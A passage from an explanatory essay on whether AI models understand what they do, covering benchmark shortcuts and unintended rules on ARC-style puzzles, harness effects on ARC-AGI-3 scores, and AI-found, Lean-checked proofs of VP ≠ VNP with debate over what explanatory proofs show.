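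People also make mistakes on the mug question and others like it. Each person answered once, and 90.8% of the answers were right, a lower rate than the top models achieved on single attempts. The comparison is uneven because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed and that at least three out of four people had solved. They also did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how many would have got all 16 answers right.

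### Right answers from the wrong rule

A test-taker can also pass an exam without the concept it tests because a wrong rule happens to give the right answers. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell uses the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping its hoof to give the answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the person asking didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's posture changed slightly, a signal the questioners didn't realise they were giving.

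Giving the horse more sums would not have exposed its rule, because the rule worked whenever the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst had to test whether the horse could do arithmetic without the questioner's signal. Researchers can check language models in a different way, by asking them to state the rule they used.

In 2025, Mitchell's group tested o3 and other reasoning models on 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. The group asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

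When the grids were written out as numbers, the best models were as accurate as people, but they more often gave an unintended rule for a correct grid. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well they found the intended rules on text and underestimate it on images.

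An unintended rule can still be a good one. Suppose the tallest shape turns red in every example and is always on the left. "Turn the leftmost shape red" then fits the examples equally well. People prefer one of these rules because they expect puzzle designers to find it more interesting, and a solver with different expectations has not made a logical mistake. The rule a model gives may also differ from the one it used, as happened when a model explained how it had added 36 and 59.

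Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, looked for wrong rules without relying on models' self-reports. They showed six models videos of moving objects and asked questions such as whether a rolling cone would reach a yellow mat. They also asked simpler questions about the same videos to check whether a model had identified the objects and could predict their movement. GPT-4o was right about the outcome 56.0% of the time when it passed all the checks on what it had seen, and 54.4% of the time when it failed at least one of them. Only about a fifth of its correct answers came from videos on which it passed all five checks.

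The researchers conclude that the models often rely on shortcuts, but guessing could explain most of this. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knows the answer 10% of the time and guesses the rest will be right 10 + 45 = 55% of the time, and more than four-fifths of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. The checks on movement mattered more for o1, which was right 60.1% of the time after passing them and 48.6% otherwise. To find shortcuts this way, researchers would need a model that is right much more often than chance.

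### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

The ConceptARC puzzles are based on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet devised to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next. The organisers also keep some puzzles secret.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was very hard for AI until recently. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best competition entry scored 24.03% on the hidden puzzles in 2025. In December 2026, the winning system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%. The systems had to run offline, so they couldn't look anything up or query a larger model.

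*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write programs that turn one grid into another, and test them on the puzzle's examples. Another stage reviews and revises the proposed solutions. Because each candidate rule is a program, a person can read it and check whether it is the intended one, which is much harder with a rule stored in a network's weights.

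Keeping the puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, noted that Google's Gemini 3 had used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although it had received only numbers and nobody had told it that 3 stands for green. Its training data must have contained a good deal about ARC. This does not mean that it had seen the hidden puzzles, but practice on similar ones could have made them more familiar, as past papers do for a student facing a new exam.

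A specialised system can also do fairly well without any general knowledge. According to Faisal, a network with just 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must work out what the actions do and how to win. Some of the games are hidden. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are new to the game, so trying everything until something works earns a low score.

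Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% on a set of non-public games in March, and that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. People can solve all the games. It would have been natural to conclude from these results that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world.

Much of the models' failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from how the test ran them. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

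Later models depend on the set-up in the same way. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next, while the alternative also preserves its internal reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard set-up, which the organisers use to compare companies' models on equal terms, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

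Zeng and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the method instead. They had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because they replayed low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. They also supplied the strategy of proposing and testing rules, so some of the credit is theirs rather than the model's.

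### What a later success shows

It matters whether the later success comes from the same model or a new one. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights did not change between its poor scores and its good ones. It could already work out the rules of these games, but the first set-up made it lose track of what it had learned. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The early scores were therefore poor evidence that Sol lacked understanding, though they showed that it couldn't make up for the lost reasoning with notes.

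When a new model succeeds, its predecessor may still have had the gap. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes recurring patterns of error found in an analysis of 160 of their games. GPT-6 Astra's success in September shows that those errors were not a permanent limit of language models, but it doesn't show that they were slips. Likewise, the potemkin study's results for GPT-4o would stand even if every current model passed.

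A new model may also pass because its developers trained it on the published test or on many imitations of it. New questions of the same type can rule out memorised answers, but to rule out intensive practice on that type, researchers need tests that use the same concept in a different form. For example, someone who understands haiku should be able to recognise, write and repair one, and explain what is wrong with a bad one, whatever form earlier tests took.

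GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence of understanding beyond its score. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also recorded each game's rules and current state in compact notes, using its own shorthand. A model that was matching the games to ones it remembered would have little use for such notes. They also resemble the short set of principles from which a person who understands something can work out the details.

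The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by these notes because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. The games are small, their rules never change without warning, and every attempt gets a clear result. Astra's success is good evidence that it can learn the rules of such a game, which is a real kind of understanding on an ability-based account, but it doesn't show how far that ability extends.

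The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Open problems in mathematics already provide such a test, because a system can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found.

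## Proofs written by AI and checked by computer

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike the model that added 36 and 59, they gave a complete justification for each answer. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in finite time. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

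A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which calculations have shortcuts. Most experts already believed it, so a system that guessed "not equal" would also have been right. The proofs added a justification, and experts have begun to describe how it works.

### Two sums that differ only in their signs

The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a larger grid, you pick one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and repeat this for every such choice. The permanent is the sum of all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works through the grid containing 1 to 9,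 which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. In the small grid, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), and multiplying down the diagonal gives the determinant, 1 × (−2) = −2. With 20 rows, this method takes a few thousand multiplications. The same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for the permanent.

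In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the exact statement in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a calculation that starts from variables and constants and only adds and multiplies, reusing earlier results as often as it likes. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. (The number of variables and the degree must also stay within such a limit.) VNP contains sums of the form

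f(x) = Σ g(x, e)

where g is in VP and e runs over all strings of m zeros and ones. There are 2ᵐ such strings, so the sum can be enormous. The permanent is in VNP, and in ordinary arithmetic it is among the hardest members, so a short circuit for it would give short circuits for everything else in VNP.

Anthropic's paper proves that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least about

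2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps, where c is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. If c were 1, this would be n² for n = 256, n³ for n of about 134 million, and so on. The power grows very slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed number. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), notes that for over forty years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent higher than about n² log n.

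### Finding and checking the proofs

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote a 70-page paper about it. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Claude also translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

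A computer can check a proof because a proof has a mechanical definition, which Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, takes from the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A program can confirm that every line obeys this rule without understanding what the lines are about. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how mathematicians adopted it to check difficult proofs of their own.

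Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. If "circuit" were defined wrongly, Lean would be checking a proof of a different theorem. So someone has to understand the definitions and the final statement, though these are far shorter than the proof.

People can also check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a new proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow worked through it for many hours until he felt sure of every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

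### Showing that and showing why

Mathematicians often say that some proofs show only that a theorem is true, while others show why. A simple example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4²).

One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If it holds for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every positive whole number.

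The other proof builds a square out of tiles. It starts with one tile, then adds an L-shaped border around two sides, then another. The numbers below show which step adds each tile.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The steps add 1, 3, 5 and 7 tiles. Enlarging a square of side n to side n + 1 always takes n tiles along each of two sides and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in total. The odd numbers, added in order from 1, make squares because each is the number of tiles needed to get from one square to the next.

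Philosophers have tried to say what the second proof has that the first lacks. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characteristic property of something the theorem mentions, so that changing that thing and adapting the proof gives a new theorem. The tile proof fits this account. If you start with two tiles side by side and build a rectangle instead, the borders contain even numbers of tiles, and 2 + 4 + 6 = 3 × 4. If you build a cube, the layers contain 1, 7 and 19 blocks, which add up to 3³ = 27.

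Marc Lange argued in 2009 that induction doesn't explain such results. A proof could equally well start from n = 5, where 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and work both upwards and downwards. If the usual proof explained the case of 5 by the case of 1, this one would do the reverse, and two facts can't explain each other. Alan Baker replied that the proof from 5 is worse because it needs two kinds of step where one is enough. Lange later proposed that a proof explains a striking feature of a theorem if it derives that feature from a similar one in the set-up. Here the striking feature is that every total is a square, and the second proof starts from a square.

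Michael Resnik and David Kushner questioned whether a proof is ever explanatory in itself, rather than for someone with a particular question. Mark Zelcer denies that mathematics contains explanations. The example gives them some support, because the 2n + 1 in the induction's expression n² + 2n + 1 is the border of the square written in symbols. A reader who notices this can get as much from the first proof as from the second. The difference may therefore lie partly in what a reader can do with a proof, which is also how Hills describes understanding why.

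### What experts could learn from the proofs

According to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases using a variant of an older tool, Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. It handles one case with a rank argument. Such arguments usually turn polynomials into grids of numbers and show that any polynomial a small circuit computes gives a grid with few independent rows, while the target polynomial gives one with many.

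The other case uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor made famous in the 19th century. It constructs a sequence that isn't on a given list, such as 010, 110 and 001. The first digit of the first sequence, the second of the second and the third of the third form 011, and changing each digit gives 100, which differs from every sequence on the list. To prove that circuits have limits, a mathematician can similarly try to construct a polynomial that differs from everything the small circuits compute. Aaronson's first impression, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that both companies' proofs carry out a difficult "compression" or "shortening" and end with diagonalisation. He thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier, a well-known obstacle that blocks many other approaches.

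Experts also learned that separating the permanent from the determinant doesn't require the advanced algebraic geometry that a research programme called geometric complexity theory had planned to use. The new proofs settle the programme's original question of how large a determinant has to be to equal a given permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid, changing one sign is enough. For a 3 × 3 grid, no change of signs works, but a 7 × 7 determinant does. The new bound implies that the required size for an n × n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n.

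It is less clear whether the proofs show why the permanent is hard. The permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, so a proof that any one polynomial in VNP is hard also shows that the permanent is hard. Diagonalisation can therefore establish that the permanent is hard without identifying the feature that makes it so. By Steiner's standard, such an argument would explain little about the permanent, even if it revealed a lot about circuits.

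### Whether people understand the result

When Anthropic published its paper, no mathematician had yet worked through the proof. For a while, people had excellent reason to believe the theorem without understanding its proof, much like the boy who learned about the wiring from his parent.

The mathematician William Thurston had argued in 1994 that this would leave out mathematicians' main aim, which he thought was to advance human understanding of mathematics. He saw proofs as only one way to do that. In his view, most people who objected to the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem wanted to understand the theorem and didn't doubt that it was true. He also described how, in his early work on foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), he proved theorems so quickly and conveyed so little of his thinking that other mathematicians left the field.

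De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, apply this view to the Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, communicate and build on. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. Now that AI can produce one without the other, they say that OpenAI has given an answer but not yet a solution. They also accept that intelligibility is not enough. Thurston presented one of his major theorems with a grand idea but incomplete proofs, and Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn called such work a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

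Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, agrees that solving problems no longer guarantees better understanding when AI does the work. He is more optimistic about the consequences, because mathematicians can still choose which questions matter and favour the solutions they learn most from. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, as mathematicians have long given it for a new proof.

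Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, wants AI tools to sustain the role of mathematical understanding in applying mathematics to the real world. Suppose a proof certified that a medical treatment works, but nobody understood why. Someone could reply to Tao that the result matters more than the understanding. People took aspirin for over 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and a patient would be foolish to refuse a cure for lack of an explanation. Mathematicians similarly rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't understood. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several important ones in his own field.

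This reply is convincing as long as the certificate covers the case at hand, because a proof guarantees a result only under its assumptions. If a patient has a kidney disease that the assumptions exclude, a doctor who knows only that the treatment is certified can't tell whether the exclusion matters. Knowing why the treatment works would help in judging that, and in inventing the next treatment. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson makes a similar point about the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. He expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas to find many uses for them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

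The gap may also close quickly. One of the October results was that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs within weeks. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got his down to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

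### Whether the system understands

An AI system's understanding of a proof needs to be tested separately from people's understanding of it. People could fail to understand a proof that the system understands perfectly well, just as students may not follow a good mathematician. They could also learn a great deal from a proof that the system found but did not understand.

Finding the proof is some evidence of understanding, because a program could not in practice have found it by trying lines of Lean at random and keeping whatever the checker accepts. Even with only two options for each of 73,000 lines, it would face about 10²¹⁹⁷⁵ combinations, which is as hopeless as Levesque's Book A. Something in the system has to pick out promising steps. But the same is true of a chess program, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has compared the Navier–Stokes result with Deep Blue's defeat of Garry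 Kasparov. Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second, and few people thought it understood chess as Kasparov did. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes ran for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years.

Better evidence of understanding would be the ability to use the method on other problems, to identify the assumptions the proof depends on, and to say what goes wrong without them. Someone who can do these things can answer versions of Woodward's questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, someone who understands the square of tiles can say what happens with even numbers or cubes.

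A natural way to alter the problem for the permanent is to use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Any argument that the permanent is hard even in this case would have to be wrong. For this case, Anthropic's paper proves the same bound for a different polynomial, based on routes that visit every point of a network once. This shows sensitivity to the assumption, but it is weak evidence of understanding because Valiant had already pointed out both the problem and the substitute polynomial.

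OpenAI has published walkthroughs of the reasoning behind some of its results on permanents, including approaches that failed. One part explains why an argument "lost control" of certain terms. Another contains a "determinant check", which presumably examines what the same argument implies for the determinant. A mathematician who understood the problem would make that check. But a walkthrough may be a neat explanation constructed afterwards, like the model's account of carrying the 1.

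There is also some sign that ideas from one proof were reused in another. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and OpenAI had reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October. Days after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, it proved that no algebraic circuit can lower it further. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had not even considered such a result possible. Both theorems set limits on the same kind of circuit. If the second proof adapts ideas from the first, that is good evidence of understanding, but the timing alone doesn't show that it does.

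The most vivid evidence on the other side comes from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, another problem OpenAI solved in October. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes her reaction to the paper. She found it almost unreadable without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. She also said it relied on earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. This omission matters most, because an author who understood the proof should be able to explain how it gets around an obstacle that stopped other researchers.

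Yet when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the construction achieved, it combined claims from across the paper into a reasonable answer. Gasarch mentions in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one. Hills's list of abilities includes explaining a proof in other words and answering questions about it. However, the model that explains a proof may not be the one that found it. Bad writing is weak evidence against understanding, since many human mathematicians write badly too.

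A stricter test would be easy to mark with Lean. Researchers could remove one assumption from a theorem and ask the model, without access to Lean, which step of the proof now fails and whether another argument could replace it. Lean would then show where the proof breaks. A model that had only learned which steps tend to be accepted should do much worse than one that knew what each step was for.

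### What is left of the claim that models only retrieve

These results refute the simplest form of the claim that language models only retrieve what they have stored, because nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to store. Aaronson mocked the claim in the title of his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A weaker version is that models retrieve and recombine techniques. Shortly before the October release, Avigad wrote that AI had solved open problems by "cobbling together available techniques", helped by having seen the whole mathematical literature and never getting tired. The proof of VP ≠ VNP partly fits this description, since Strassen's tool and diagonalisation are both decades old. But *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians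 had before. Moshkovitz likewise called the central construction in the Unique Games proof completely new and compared it to something alien.

Recombining old ideas is also much of what mathematicians do. Choosing which ones to combine and adapting them until they fit takes some grasp of how they depend on one another. Avigad's better objection concerns the rarer work of introducing new concepts. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture that introduced a new way of thinking about space, and Einstein built on it decades later. Avigad points out that no training process that rewards solved problems could have measured the lecture's value at the time, so a system could be excellent at proving theorems and still not produce concepts like Riemann's.

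Fortnow takes a similar view of P versus NP, the more famous problem on which Valiant modelled his own. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he still believes that it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he hoped only that AI might one day fill in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine that it would soon find proofs itself. The new proofs appeared a few weeks after he wrote this, but they don't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate the individual digits of a number as well as add and multiply.
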